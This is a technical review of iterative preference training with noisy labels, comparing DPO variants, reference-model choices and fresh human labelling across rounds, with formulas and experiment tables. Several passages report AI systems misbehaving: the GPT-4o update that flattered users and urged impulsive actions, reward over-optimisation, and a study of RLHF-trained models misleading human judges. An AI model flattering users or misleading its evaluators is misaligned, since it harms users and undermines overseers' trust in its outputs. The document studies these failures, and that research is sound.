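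Individual flips are also harder to detect when the reward gap is small. Luo and colleagues consider a judge who knows the true reward gap $d$ and must decide from one label whether it was flipped, with both possibilities equally likely beforehand. The judge is wrong with probability $1/(1+e^{|d|})$. This error rate is 10% for a 90% preference and 45% for a gap of 0.2, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

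### rDPO with the wrong flip rate

Suppose a developer keeps the assumed rate $\varepsilon$ from the first round, while the true rate is now $q$. Let $u$ again be the margin in favour of the response the annotator chose. The expected rDPO loss is

$$\frac{(1-q)\big[(1-\varepsilon)\ell(u) - \varepsilon\ell(-u)\big] + q\big[(1-\varepsilon)\ell(-u) - \varepsilon\ell(u)\big]}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Collecting the terms in $\ell(u)$ and $\ell(-u)$ gives

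$$(1-\rho)\,\ell(u) + \rho\,\ell(-u), \qquad \rho = \frac{q-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

This is the expected loss of plain DPO when a share $\rho$ of the labels is flipped. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and $q = 0.3$, training behaves as if 17% of the labels were still flipped. A 90% preference then comes out as 77%, and a 60% preference as 57%.

For the egg pair, where the true margin is 2.20, an assumed rate of 20% leads to these best margins:

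| True flip rate | Residual rate $\rho$ | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −17% | 1.52 | 0.81 | no upper limit |
| 15% | −8% | 1.27 | 0.70 | 3.37 |
| 20% | 0% | 1.05 | 0.59 | 2.20 |
| 30% | 17% | 0.66 | 0.39 | 1.19 |
| 40% | 33% | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.55 |

If the assumed rate is too low, the main effect is to reduce progress. rDPO still gets closer to the true margin than DPO does, and further rounds can make up some of the difference. If the assumed rate is too high, $\rho$ is negative, and training pushes margins beyond what people's preferences justify. At a true rate of 10%, the margin grows without limit on every pair where more than 87.5% of people agree. On pairs with less agreement, it stays finite but is still too large.

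Luo and colleagues simulated the extreme case, in which no labels are flipped but the method assumes that some are. The relative error in the learned preference was 0.16 for DPO, 0.45 for rDPO, and 0.31 for a correction based on the exact likelihood of the recorded labels.

A loss of this last kind is the subject of a more optimistic claim. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, object that rDPO needs a precise flip rate, which is hard to get. Their loss is

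$$-\log\frac{e^{m}+a}{e^{m}+1}, \qquad a = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$$

Apart from a constant, this is FA-DPO's loss with the same rate for every pair. They report that it still reaches the right optimum when the assumed rate $a$ is too high, so a developer can set $a$ high enough to cover the noise.

However, they assume that without noise everyone would prefer the same response. The right margin is then infinite, so no margin can be too large. For a 90% preference, their loss has the same best margins as the rDPO column above, including the missing upper limit. But its gradient, unlike rDPO's, fades to zero as the margin grows, so erring on the high side is less risky than with rDPO.

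### What a correct rate leaves uncorrected

Even when Luo and colleagues gave rDPO the true flip rate, it recovered only part of the win rate that DPO had lost: about 85% at 10% flips, 59% at 20% and 35% at 30%. If the flip rate rises over the rounds, a larger share of the loss will remain each time, even with a perfect estimate of the rate.

Correcting for random flips does not remove systematic error and can make it worse. Suppose annotators give the four-minute egg answer its three-point bonus for the chemistry paragraph, and random flips then reverse 20% of the labels. DPO's optimal margin for the ten-minute answer is −0.47. Given the correct flip rate, rDPO's is −0.80, because the flips had weakened the bias along with the rest of the preference signal. If the two answers start out equally probable and each round reaches its optimum at $\beta = 1$, the ten-minute answer's share after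 three rounds is 20% under DPO and 8% under rDPO.

When Luo and colleagues made the label flips depend on a feature unrelated to quality, rDPO improved the estimate of the preference's strength but not of its direction.

A correction also can't fix a mistake that is already in the reference model. Even if rDPO learns exactly the right reward in the second round, the new policy inherits the mistake. The loss doesn't reflect it because every margin starts at zero.

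One alternative is to retrain the model from scratch each round instead of carrying it forward. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) uses comparisons to decide whether a model-written answer should replace one in the fine-tuning dataset, then retrains on the revised dataset. This outperformed DPO when the comparisons were unreliable, both in simulations and with people working under time pressure. Mistakes end up in the dataset, where someone can still find them, but they can spread because the model that proposes new answers has learned from the old mistakes.

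### Estimating the rate in each round

The direct way to update $\varepsilon$ is to draw a random sample of the current round's pairs, have careful people relabel them, and count how often the recorded labels differ from theirs. With 200 checked pairs and a true rate of 20%, the standard error is about 3 percentage points. Dividing by $1-2\varepsilon$, as in the formula for $\rho$, gives a typical residual rate of 5%. At a true rate of 40%, the standard error is only slightly larger, but the typical residual rate is 17%. Reducing it to 5% would take about 2,400 checked pairs.

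Close pairs make this count unreliable, because at a gap of one point, two careful people disagree 39% of the time even without any flips. The checkers would have to exclude every pair on which they disagree among themselves, and the developer would have to assume that flips are as common on close pairs as on clear ones.

Checking labels can also show that the errors aren't random. If 40 of the 200 recorded labels are wrong, and each error is equally likely to favour the longer or the shorter response, there is only about a 1% chance that 28 or more favour the longer one.

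*Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) estimates a flip rate without checked labels. The method fits a reward to most of the comparisons, freezes it, and then estimates the flip rate and the scale of the reward together on the held-out comparisons. Estimating the rate on the training comparisons would give too low a value, presumably because the fitted reward has already adapted to some of the wrong labels. The rate must be below one half, because flipping 70% of the labels looks the same as reversing every preference and flipping 30%.

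This approach also depends on clear pairs, since only they distinguish random flips from weak preferences. On close pairs, a 20% flip rate looks almost the same as rewards 40% smaller. So as the policy's responses converge, it becomes harder to tell a rising flip rate from a shrinking difference in quality.

### Experiments over several rounds

Very few experiments apply a flip correction over several rounds of preference training. In one clear case, *Spread Preference Annotation*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral-7B on 2,000 labelled pairs and then ran three rounds in which the model labelled its own responses. Their method, SPA, applies cDPO's label smoothing only to the 10% of pairs on which the model is least confident, and treats those labels as 90% likely to be right.

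The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 14.4% without smoothing and 14.7% with it. It rose to 15.4% when an extrapolated version of the policy, meant to imitate a better-aligned model, selected the doubtful pairs. The correction was small, since smoothing a tenth of the pairs by 10% shifts only 1% of the total label weight. The gain could also be due to chance, since the full method's win rate after two rounds ranged from 13.8% to 16.4% across three different samples of the 2,000 starting pairs.

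The other candidate is the rDPO baseline in *TPMM-DPO*, a study with three rounds and new random label flips in each. With 10% of labels flipped, rDPO's win rate against the starting model was 65.9%. The paper lists DPO's results by round but gives a single entry for rDPO without specifying the round, so it is unclear whether rDPO ran for one round or three. *TPMM-DPO* groups rDPO with methods aimed mainly at single-round noise, but that group also includes SPA, which ran for three rounds.

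Removing the flips can't fully explain rDPO's score. DPO without flips reached 58.2% after one round and 63.9% after three, and a perfect correction should only match those figures. rDPO's larger gradient weights may have helped. The flip rate stayed the same in every round, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when it changes.

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) reports a related experiment on training with right-or-wrong rewards for maths and code. GRPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several answers from the current policy and compares each one's reward with the group's average. If a share $\rho^+$ of wrong answers receives a reward by mistake and a share $\rho^-$ of right answers receives none, the expected difference in reward between right and wrong answers is multiplied by $1-\rho^+-\rho^-$.

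They prove that with a fixed reference, repeated updates on noisy rewards settle at a lower success rate than they would with correct rewards. For a model that initially solves half the problems, with $\beta = 1$, their formula gives a success rate that levels off at about 78% when both error rates are 20%, and approaches 100% when both are zero. More updates don't close the gap, because the noise weakens the reward signal but not the KL penalty.

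El Mansouri and colleagues then estimated the error rates of existing reward models and corrected for them during training. Accuracy rose by up to 6.7 percentage points on maths and 1.5 on code. Misjudging the error rates does less harm here than in rDPO. In the variant that only subtracts the group's average, the mistake rescales the whole signal, which has the same effect as changing $\beta$. If both rates are actually 30% and the developer assumes 20%, the corrected signal has two thirds of its proper strength but still favours the right answers. This holds only if the errors are random among the answers to a prompt. If the policy starts producing wrong answers that the reward model accepts, training will make them more common, and the old estimate of $\rho^+$ will then be too low.

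## Choosing the reference model for each round

A noise-correcting loss can't remove a mistake that is already in the reference model, so the choice of reference affects how long old mistakes last. A developer can keep the first model as the reference throughout, replace it with the latest policy after every round, move it part of the way toward the latest policy, or merge several checkpoints (saved versions of the policy) into one.

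Let $L_t$ be the log-odds of the better of two responses over the worse one after round $t$, $R_t$ the same log-odds under that round's reference, and $g_t$ the learned reward gap. If every round reaches its optimum,

$$L_t = R_t + g_t/\beta$$

If the first model stays the reference, $R_t$ always equals $L_0$, and a mistake in $g_1$ has no direct effect on round two. If the latest policy becomes the reference, $R_t = L_{t-1}$ and the whole mistake stays in the reference. Moving the reference 60% of the way to the latest policy keeps 60% of the mistake. An equal average of all checkpoints keeps half of a mistake from round one and a third of a mistake from round two, assuming that averaging the models' weights also averages their log-probabilities, which is roughly true for checkpoints that are close together.

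The table shows an error over three rounds. The first two columns of numbers give it as a multiple of the error in a single round. The last column uses the earlier example, with a true gap of 0.2 points and independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.3.

| Reference | Round-one error left after round three | Total if every round has the same error | Chance of the wrong order with random errors |
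|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0 | 1 | 25% |
| Equal average of all checkpoints | 0.5 | 1.8 | 15% |
| Moved 60% towards the latest policy | 0.6 | 2.2 | 13% |
| Latest policy | 1 | 3 | 12% |

None of these choices corrects a constant bias, because the bias and the true gap accumulate by the same factors. If the bias is larger than the true gap, the reference only determines how far the policy moves in the wrong direction.

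When errors are random and independent, replacing the reference every round works best because the errors average out. A fixed reference loses this benefit unless the developer trains on the pairs from all rounds together. So in this simple model, replacing the reference does not make random flips build up faster than progress does.

### Updating the reference on a fixed dataset

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, update the reference model while the policy trains on a fixed dataset. Their method, TR-DPO (TR stands for "trust region"), has a soft version that blends a share of the policy's weights into the reference after every training step, and a hard version that copies the policy into the reference at fixed intervals, such as every 512 steps. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a combination of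 the two that blends the weights only at fixed intervals.

Gorbatovski and colleagues updated the reference model to reduce over-optimisation. DPO often lowers the probability of both responses in a pair, which moves probability to responses outside the dataset. As the margins grow, the loss surface flattens, and they suspect that this makes the shift hard to reverse. Updating the reference returns the margins to zero and restores the curvature.

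Updating the reference model frequently has mixed effects when some labels are wrong. It holds the margins near zero, so wrong labels don't gain weight relative to correct ones as training goes on. But it also removes a limit on the policy. In plain DPO, if 20% of labels are flipped, the policy stops at a margin of 1.39 even when everyone agrees on the better answer. With a moving reference, the policy can keep moving, and a pair whose only label is wrong keeps a weight of about 0.5 on every pass. If the soft version blends 60% of the policy into the reference at each step, the reference trails the policy by less than one step, and the penalty barely restrains the policy.

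TR-DPO moved the policy further from the first model, but at the same large KL divergence, GPT-4 gave its responses higher quality scores than DPO's. Lowering $\beta$ in plain DPO didn't have the same effect. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-controlled win rate of Llama-3-8B rose from 18.2% with DPO to 27.3% with TR-DPO's soft updates and 27.7% with its hard updates. Gorbatovski and colleagues took the DPO figure from another paper and copied its setup, so small differences in training may account for part of the gain. In their own comparisons on Pythia models of three sizes, TR-DPO beat DPO more often than it lost in 8 of 12 cases. None of the main experiments involved flipped labels.

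In *sDPO*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) replaced the reference model between portions of an existing dataset. They trained the 10.7-billion-parameter model SOLAR on about 12,000 pairs from one source, then used the result as both the starting point and the reference for training on about 60,000 pairs from another. The average score on four benchmarks was 74.3, compared with 72.7 for DPO on all the data at once. When they divided the data at random instead of putting the easier source first, the score was 72.6. So the gain seems to come from the order of the data, since replacing the reference did not raise the score by itself.

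Kim and colleagues see the reference as a lower bound, because the DPO loss pushes the policy's log-odds for the chosen response above the reference's. A better reference therefore raises the bound. By the same logic, a reference that has learned from wrong labels makes the bound too low on similar pairs, so the policy can exceed it while still preferring the worse answer.

Kim and colleagues also measured what happens when the reference has already been trained on the pairs. On the second portion of the data, the average log-odds of the chosen response were −38.6 under the original model and −25.1 after training on the first portion. After training on the second portion, they were 84.4, which Kim and colleagues attribute to overfitting. When repeated training reuses old pairs, replacing the reference resets the margin on a memorised pair to zero, and the next round pushes the model toward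 the same label again, whether it is right or wrong.

### Weighting labels by the reference's agreement

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *AIPO*, train on new responses and replace the reference model in each round. With total data held constant, they got better results from many small rounds than from a few large ones. They credit both the new responses and the updated reference, but the random split in sDPO suggests that the new responses matter more.

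The new pairs were hard to label because the two responses were so alike. On a scale where identical texts score 1, the average similarity between chosen and rejected responses was 0.86 when Mistral-7B wrote both, compared with 0.64 for the responses in UltraFeedback. Shen and colleagues argue that a reward model struggles to rank such pairs and that DPO then pushes too hard on the result. Their loss takes the reference's own preference into account:

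$$\text{loss} = -\log\sigma\big(m - \alpha\beta\, s_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $s_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference's log-odds for the chosen response over the rejected one, and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. If the reference already gives the chosen response a higher probability, the pair gets more weight than in DPO and a higher target margin. If the label contradicts the reference, the pair gets less weight. This weighting reduces the effect of wrong labels as long as the reference is mostly right. But once the reference contains a mistake from an earlier round, the weighting reduces the effect of the correct labels that could fix it.

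The effect over several rounds follows from the best margin. If a share $q$ of labels favours one response, that margin is $\log\big(q/(1-q)\big) + \alpha\beta\,s_{\text{ref}}$, where $s_{\text{ref}}$ is now the reference's log-odds for that response. With the latest policy as reference, this gives

$$L_t = (1+\alpha)\,L_{t-1} + g_t/\beta$$

Each round thus enlarges the preferences the policy already had. If $\alpha = 0.2$, for example, an error from round one is 1.44 times its original size after round three, and correct preferences grow by the same factor. This formula omits a term in the full AIPO loss that raises the probability of the chosen response.

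The agreement term does counteract one systematic error. Longer responses have lower total probabilities, so $s_{\text{ref}}$ tends to be negative when the chosen response is the longer one, and the pair gets less weight. This helps because responses grew much longer over the rounds under ordinary DPO. With the agreement term, Shen and colleagues got similar performance from much shorter responses. They didn't inject any flips, so their results provide little evidence about random errors.

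### Merging past checkpoints

*TPMM-DPO* starts from the claim that replacing the reference every round lets label noise accumulate. Its remedy is to build each new reference from all the policies so far:

$$\theta_{\text{ref}} = \sum_{i=0}^{t} c_i\,\theta^{(i)}$$

Here $\theta^{(0)}$ stands for the weights of the first model and $\theta^{(i)}$ for those of the policy after round $i$. The coefficients $c_i$ are positive and add up to one. The method freezes the checkpoints and learns only the coefficients, by minimising

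$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\, s_{\text{ref}}\big) - \lambda H(c), \qquad H(c) = -\sum_i c_i \log c_i$$

As in AIPO, $s_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's log-odds for the chosen response, and here the reference is the merged model. The first term favours checkpoints that agree with the preference labels. Random label flips weaken this signal but don't reverse it, so the coefficients can still shift away from a checkpoint that a bad round damaged. If the labels are systematically biased, the same term favours the checkpoint that has learned the bias best.

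The second term lowers the loss when the coefficients are spread more evenly across checkpoints. With three checkpoints, the entropy $H$ is at most $\log 3$, or about 1.1, so at $\lambda = 0.1$ equal coefficients lower the loss by 0.11 compared with putting all the weight on one checkpoint. Without the entropy term, the coefficients collapsed onto one checkpoint. In the runs with 10% flips, the win rate was 63.0% at $\lambda = 0$, peaked at 68.4% at $\lambda = 0.1$, and fell to 64.8% at $\lambda = 0.5$, where the coefficients are nearly equal. A simple average of the checkpoints gave 63.7%.

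The experiment used Llama3.2-3B, a small open model, first fine-tuned on 10,000 good answers from HH-RLHF. In round one, the model trained on 12,000 preference pairs from the helpfulness part of the same dataset. In each later round, the current policy wrote new responses to the training prompts, and UltraRM-13B, a public reward model, picked the better ones. The experiment then flipped a set share of the labels at random. Every round was a single pass with $\beta = 0.1$.

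GPT-4.1-nano compared the responses with those of the fine-tuned starting model on 1,000 test prompts. The two methods share round one, because only one checkpoint exists at that point. The win rates were:

| Flipped labels | Round 1, both | Round 2, latest policy as reference | Round 3, latest policy as reference | Round 2, merged reference | Round 3, merged reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
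| 0% | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 | 66.1 | 70.8 |
| 10% | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 | 62.9 | 68.4 |
| 30% | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 | 57.4 | 58.9 |
| 50% | 50.6 | 50.1 | 49.0 | 51.3 | 50.1 |
| 70% | 49.2 | 46.7 | 42.8 | 48.5 | 46.4 |

### Whether the noise accumulates

The win rate falls most steeply when 70% of labels are flipped. Most labels then favour the worse response, so the fall means that training works but has the wrong target. *TPMM-DPO* instead cites it as a sign that noise builds up over the rounds. With the merged reference, the win rate ends higher, at 46.4%, because the policy learned the reversed preference less thoroughly, which is a doubtful kind of robustness.

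At 50% flips, the labels contain no information about quality. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025), which flips labels about which of two preferences is stronger, treats its own 50% condition as removing the signal rather than testing robustness. The 50% row is still useful here because three rounds of pure noise should show whether random errors compound into serious damage. The win rate ended at 49.0%, indistinguishable from the starting model's 50%.

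In the remaining rows, 10% and 30% flips, ordinary iterative DPO improves in round two and declines in round three, while the run without flips keeps improving. The gap to the run without flips goes from 1.4 to 0.5 to 4.2 points at 10% flips, and from 5.2 to 6.6 to 10.7 points at 30%. The decline in round three is the evidence for accumulation. A widening gap alone wouldn't be enough, because the gap would also widen if flips slowed every round by the same proportion, but the noisy runs would then keep improving.

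That decline is 1.8 points at 10% flips and 2.2 points at 30%. The table has no error bars, but with 1,000 prompts the standard error of a difference between two checkpoints is up to about 2.2 points, so either decline could be chance. Two other measurements make a real decline more likely in the 10% run. On 1,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, which the model had not trained on, the win rate fell from 57.4% to 51.1%. A length-controlled win rate against GPT-4.1-nano's own responses fell from 28.7% to 23.4%. But the paper gives these figures only for 10% flips, so we can't tell whether the run without flips would also have declined on them.

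UltraRM's score for the responses also fell in round three of the 10% run, from 0.621 to 0.589. A score from the model that supplied the labels is normally weak evidence of quality, because a policy can raise it by learning that model's biases, but those biases can't easily explain a drop. The weaker KL penalty after three rounds isn't enough to explain it either, since the run without flips had the same penalty and its win rate rose. The flips and the weak penalty may do harm together, with chance errors in each batch changing the policy more when the penalty is weak.

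These results come from one 3-billion-parameter model, apparently with one training run per condition, and from a small automated judge whose preferences may differ from people's. The labeller also changed after round one, from the people who labelled HH-RLHF to UltraRM, so the round number isn't the only difference between rounds. The 0% row also contains errors, because some of the human labels in round one were already wrong.

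Merging is better supported as a general improvement than as a remedy for noise. After three rounds, using the merged reference instead of the latest policy adds 6.9 points with no flips, 8.7 with 10% and 5.7 with 30%, so most of the benefit is there without any injected noise. Flipping 10% of the labels lowers the score by 4.2 points with the latest policy as reference and by 2.4 with the merged one. Flipping 30% lowers it by 10.7 and 11.9 points, so merging doesn't reduce the damage at that noise level.

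It is also unclear how much the merging itself contributes, because no run keeps the first model as the reference throughout. Any merged reference is closer to the first model than the latest policy is, and that alone might help. The result at $\lambda = 0$ may be evidence of this, since the method scored 63.0% and ordinary iterative DPO scored 59.7%. The two methods would be identical if the coefficients had collapsed onto the latest checkpoint. The difference is small enough to be chance, but the coefficients may also have settled on an older checkpoint.

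*TPMM-DPO* cites *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO* (Tu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) for the harm that noise does, and it copies their way of flipping labels. But their flip test covers only a single round, so it can't show whether the harm accumulates over rounds. No other experiment appears to inject flips into several rounds of preference training for a language model and report the results by round. The nearest parallel is Wei and Zhang's image model, whose average reward rose slightly under 20% random flips and then fluctuated.

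Tu and colleagues trained over several rounds without adding label flips, and performance on reasoning tasks rose and then levelled off. They write their loss with the first model as the reference. In that case, the formula for $L_t$ predicts a plateau, because the log-odds stop growing once the learned reward gap stops changing. A late stall can therefore occur without injected noise.

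## Fresh human labels in every round

The most direct way to get new evidence about preferences is to have people compare the latest policy's responses in every round.

These comparisons are especially useful because a policy trained on a reward model's scores produces more of the answers that the reward model overrates. Suppose that in five of the first batch's 10,000 pairs, one answer cites an invented study and the other doesn't, and that people prefer the honest answer 75% of the time. At least three of the five labels will favour the invented study with a probability of about 10%, and the reward model may then learn to overrate such answers. A policy trained on its scores might cite invented studies in 30% of its answers. In the next batch, 4,200 of the 10,000 pairs will have one answer of each kind, and about 3,150 labels will favour the honest one. Without the new batch, the reward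 model would have only the original five labels for this comparison.

This works only if people notice the problem, because fresh labels can correct a reward model's errors about people's judgments but not errors in the judgments themselves. If 60% of people find answers with an invented study more convincing, about 2,520 of those 4,200 labels will favour the invention, and the next reward model will make the same mistake with higher confidence than the first.

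### Four rounds with a simulated labeller

Wolf and colleagues tested this correction over four rounds with small models. The policy was Pythia-410M, and most of the reward models that trained it had 70 million parameters. A reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human labellers. In each round, it labelled the latest policy's responses to 1,000 instructions, and a new small reward model learned from these labels. PPO then trained a policy on the small model's scores for 6,000 steps. The researchers used the large model's scores on 2,000 other instructions as the measure of the policy's true quality. The KL penalty had a weight of only 0.0001, so almost nothing limited over-optimisation.

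In the first round, true quality collapsed once the policy's KL divergence from the starting model passed about 200. By the fourth round, the small reward model's scores were much closer to the large model's, and policies that restarted from the fine-tuned model kept a positive true score even at high divergence. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained in the fourth.

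Wolf and colleagues compared several ways of carrying information from one round to the next:

| What carries over | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs | Latest round only, a sample of constant size, or all rounds | Using all rounds worked best |
| Reward models | Latest model, average score, lowest score, or averaged weights | Little difference at 70 million parameters; at 160 million, average and lowest scores came close to using all pairs |
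| Starting policy | Fine-tuned model, latest policy, or a blend | The fine-tuned model was the most reliable |

Pooling all the pairs gives the reward model more data, which is an advantage separate from freshness. By the fourth round, the pooled reward model had learned from 4,000 pairs and the others from 1,000. A run with 4,000 labels on the first policy's responses would show how much the extra data contributes. But the runs that used only the newest 1,000 pairs also did much better in round four than in round one, so fresh labels helped even without more data.

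When each round continued from the latest policy, the policy over-optimised again in the second round, and its average true score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth, despite the new labels. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to lost variety, because after long optimisation a policy produces few different responses to select from during training. Blending the starting weights with those of the latest policy gave steady improvement, but it didn't match a full restart and didn't recover the most over-optimised runs.

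An over-optimised policy is a useful source of comparisons because its responses contain what the small reward model overrated, but it is a poor starting point for further training. The best recipe kept the labels from every round and discarded the policy.

Wolf and colleagues don't describe adding any label noise. Their labels come from the same model that defines true quality, so the test couldn't detect any bias in the labeller. The experiment shows that fresh labels can correct a reward model's own errors when the labeller is reliable, but it doesn't test random flips or mistakes that people share.

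Flipped labels would probably make it more important to pool data from all rounds. With 25% random flips, estimating a preference equally well takes about four times as many labels. Each round's 1,000 labels would be about as informative as 250 clean ones, and all four rounds together about as informative as 1,000. A model trained on only the newest pairs might no longer improve from one round to the next.

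In an earlier study, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used the same large labeller for a single round and flipped 25% of its labels. They trained five reward models on these labels, each with a different random seed. When they used the average of the five scores to pick the best of up to 12,500 responses, over-optimisation appeared with the flips but not without them. When they used the lowest score instead, it did not appear in either case. Repeating Wolf and colleagues' four rounds with these flips would show whether new labels make up for the noise or over-optimisation returns.

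### Disagreement and continuous updates

A larger simulation includes ordinary disagreement but no flipped labels. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 simulated choices. They simulated each choice by scoring the responses with a larger reward model, trained on human feedback, and drawing the preferred one at random with the Bradley-Terry probability.

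One version of the training collected all its labels on the starting model's responses. A second version, close to Wolf and colleagues' best recipe, stopped after every 25,600 choices, trained a new reward model on all choices so far and restarted the policy. Two others updated the reward model and the policy after every 64 choices. All three versions with fresh labels did much better than the first. The best of them needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the first version's result with 200,000.

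Part of that gain came from choosing which responses to compare. The policy wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and 100 small networks predicted which response in each pair the simulated labeller would prefer. The labeller then judged the pair on which the predictions varied most. This method avoids pairs with an obvious winner. It also avoids pairs that are merely close, because all the networks predict an even split on them. But it misses pairs on which all the networks make the same wrong prediction. The networks may share some mistakes because they are small additions to one underlying model.

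The two continuous versions never restarted the policy, yet they avoided the trouble Wolf and colleagues had when they continued training from the latest policy. A likely reason is that the policy changes only slightly before new labels arrive.

With continuous updating alone, however, the policy improved for a while and then collapsed, even though no labels had been flipped. In the original update, each response's training signal is its predicted chance of winning minus one half, so the signals for the two responses in a pair add up to zero. Asghari and colleagues added a small positive constant to every signal, and the policy no longer collapsed.

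### How developers collect labels over rounds

Anthropic was early to collect human labels repeatedly, in its 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant. According to Wolf and colleagues, it did this to fix reward models that were unreliable for high-scoring responses, which were rare in the first data. Anthropic restarted the policy from the fine-tuned model in every round. In 2023, Meta collected labels in weekly batches for Llama 2.

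Nie and colleagues describe such a process in detail in Meta's more recent work on chat characters. Each cycle begins when a new version goes into use. Annotators judge the last response in recorded conversations, or chat with a character themselves and compare two responses at every turn. New reward models then learn from all the comparisons collected so far. The next version starts again from Llama 3.1 70B and goes through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and finally reinforcement learning, which uses a moving average of checkpoints as the reference.

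Wolf and colleagues also got their best results by pooling the comparisons and restarting the policy. But a mistake can still pass from one model to the next through the fine-tuning demonstrations, even if the new model inherits none of the old one's weights. Meta's fine-tuning data include responses that recent models wrote and reward models selected. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company updates ChatGPT by fine-tuning a pre-trained model on responses from people or existing models, then applying reinforcement learning with several reward signals.

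Version 12 of Meta's characters is an example of a failed round. A reward model trained on users' conversations scored its responses higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, a higher win rate than most successful versions had. Under a reward model trained on internal conversations, the win rate was only 43.7%. In a week-long test with users, engagement depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that version 12 had been over-optimised for the first reward model. They now aim for a win rate of about 60% and treat anything above 65% as a warning.

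The next three versions again improved engagement. Version 14 raised engagement depth by 11.2% and engagement breadth, which measures how regularly people use the characters, by 8.8%. This is evidence that a process with fresh labels can recover from a bad round, but only weak evidence that the labels were responsible. After version 12 used too many emojis, Meta also limited how far it optimised against the reward model and changed its annotation guidelines and data mix.

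Targeted labels can also correct a known fault in a reward model. Meta's reward model scored English replies higher when people wrote in Hindi. The team collected extra comparisons and added suitable training examples, and the rate of replies in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%.

### What agreement between annotators can hide

Nie and colleagues also tested how much disagreement matters. Three annotators judged each pair in a set of users' conversations. The team then trained reward models on different selections of these labels, and tested them both on single labels picked at random and on pairs where all three annotators agreed. For reward models that score one response at a time, accuracy was:

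| Training labels | Test on random single labels | Test on unanimous labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.0% | 66.8% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0% | 70.9% |
| All three labels for each pair | 58.9% | 70.6% |
| One random label for each pair | 60.2% | 71.0% |

Removing disputed pairs made practically no difference in the training data but a large difference in the test data. This is because training had improved the reward models by about four points, and most of that gain didn't show up when they were tested against single labels. A developer who checks each round's reward model against single labels could wrongly conclude that the new data hadn't improved it.

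Unanimous labels can still be wrong, because selecting for agreement removes random errors but concentrates the errors that annotators share. In the egg example with the three-point bonus for the chemistry paragraph, 69% of annotators choose the worse answer. If three annotators judge the pair independently and the developer keeps only unanimous verdicts, 92% of the remaining labels are wrong.

### Length, agreement and persuasive mistakes

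A developer who knows about a shared bias can try to keep it out of the data. Meta filters its comparisons by how much the two responses differ in length and number of emojis, so that a reward model can't rely on either. The average response length stayed between about 50 and 65 tokens across all 15 versions, whereas Shen and colleagues saw responses grow longer under ordinary DPO.

A preference for agreement is harder to filter out, because agreeing with someone is often correct. In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. In training the update, the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.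 OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

More human feedback didn't reveal the problem before release. A small group of users tried the model and seemed to like it, and the automated evaluations generally looked good. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI followed the users' verdict. The experts' feedback was more useful because they were judging something other than whether they liked the model. If people reward flattery during training, similar people will probably approve of it during testing, so a test based on their approval would probably miss it.

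Nie and colleagues found that people often give thumbs-up ratings at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, and that they tend to rate the final answer rather than the clarifying question that made it possible. A model trained to predict these ratings therefore favours flattery and long answers. Meta uses such models to help select fine-tuning examples, but not as a direct reward in reinforcement learning.

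Persuasive mistakes could be worse, because even a conscientious annotator may miss them. The best-known evidence comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), in which Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models to answer questions about long texts, with an argument for each answer, and to write Python programs. For the questions, they used two reward models, one trained on judgments of the same task and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, as a stand-in for the simple checks that people make.

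People then judged whether answers from before and after training were correct, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program. They approved more of the answers after training, but the share of correct answers hardly changed:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Human error rate before | Human error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
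| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The questions had two possible answers, so an error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing.

These results are now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they fixed the problems in one experiment and reran it, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, but the figures in the table are poor evidence for how large that effect is in normal training.

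### From biased feedback to compounding

The GPT-4o case shows that biased feedback can make a model worse, but it involved only one update. Wen and colleagues' models also went through only one training run, so neither case could show errors growing over repeated rounds.

Showing that would take several rounds with the same rater bias, a matching run with accurate labels, and a measure of quality that doesn't share the bias.

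Meta's 15 versions cover repeated rounds, but there is no matching run for comparison. From the first version to the last, the share of responses with emojis more than tripled, and the share with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%. Annotators' tastes may have accumulated over the versions. Users may also want cheerful characters, and Meta counts the more positive tone as an improvement.

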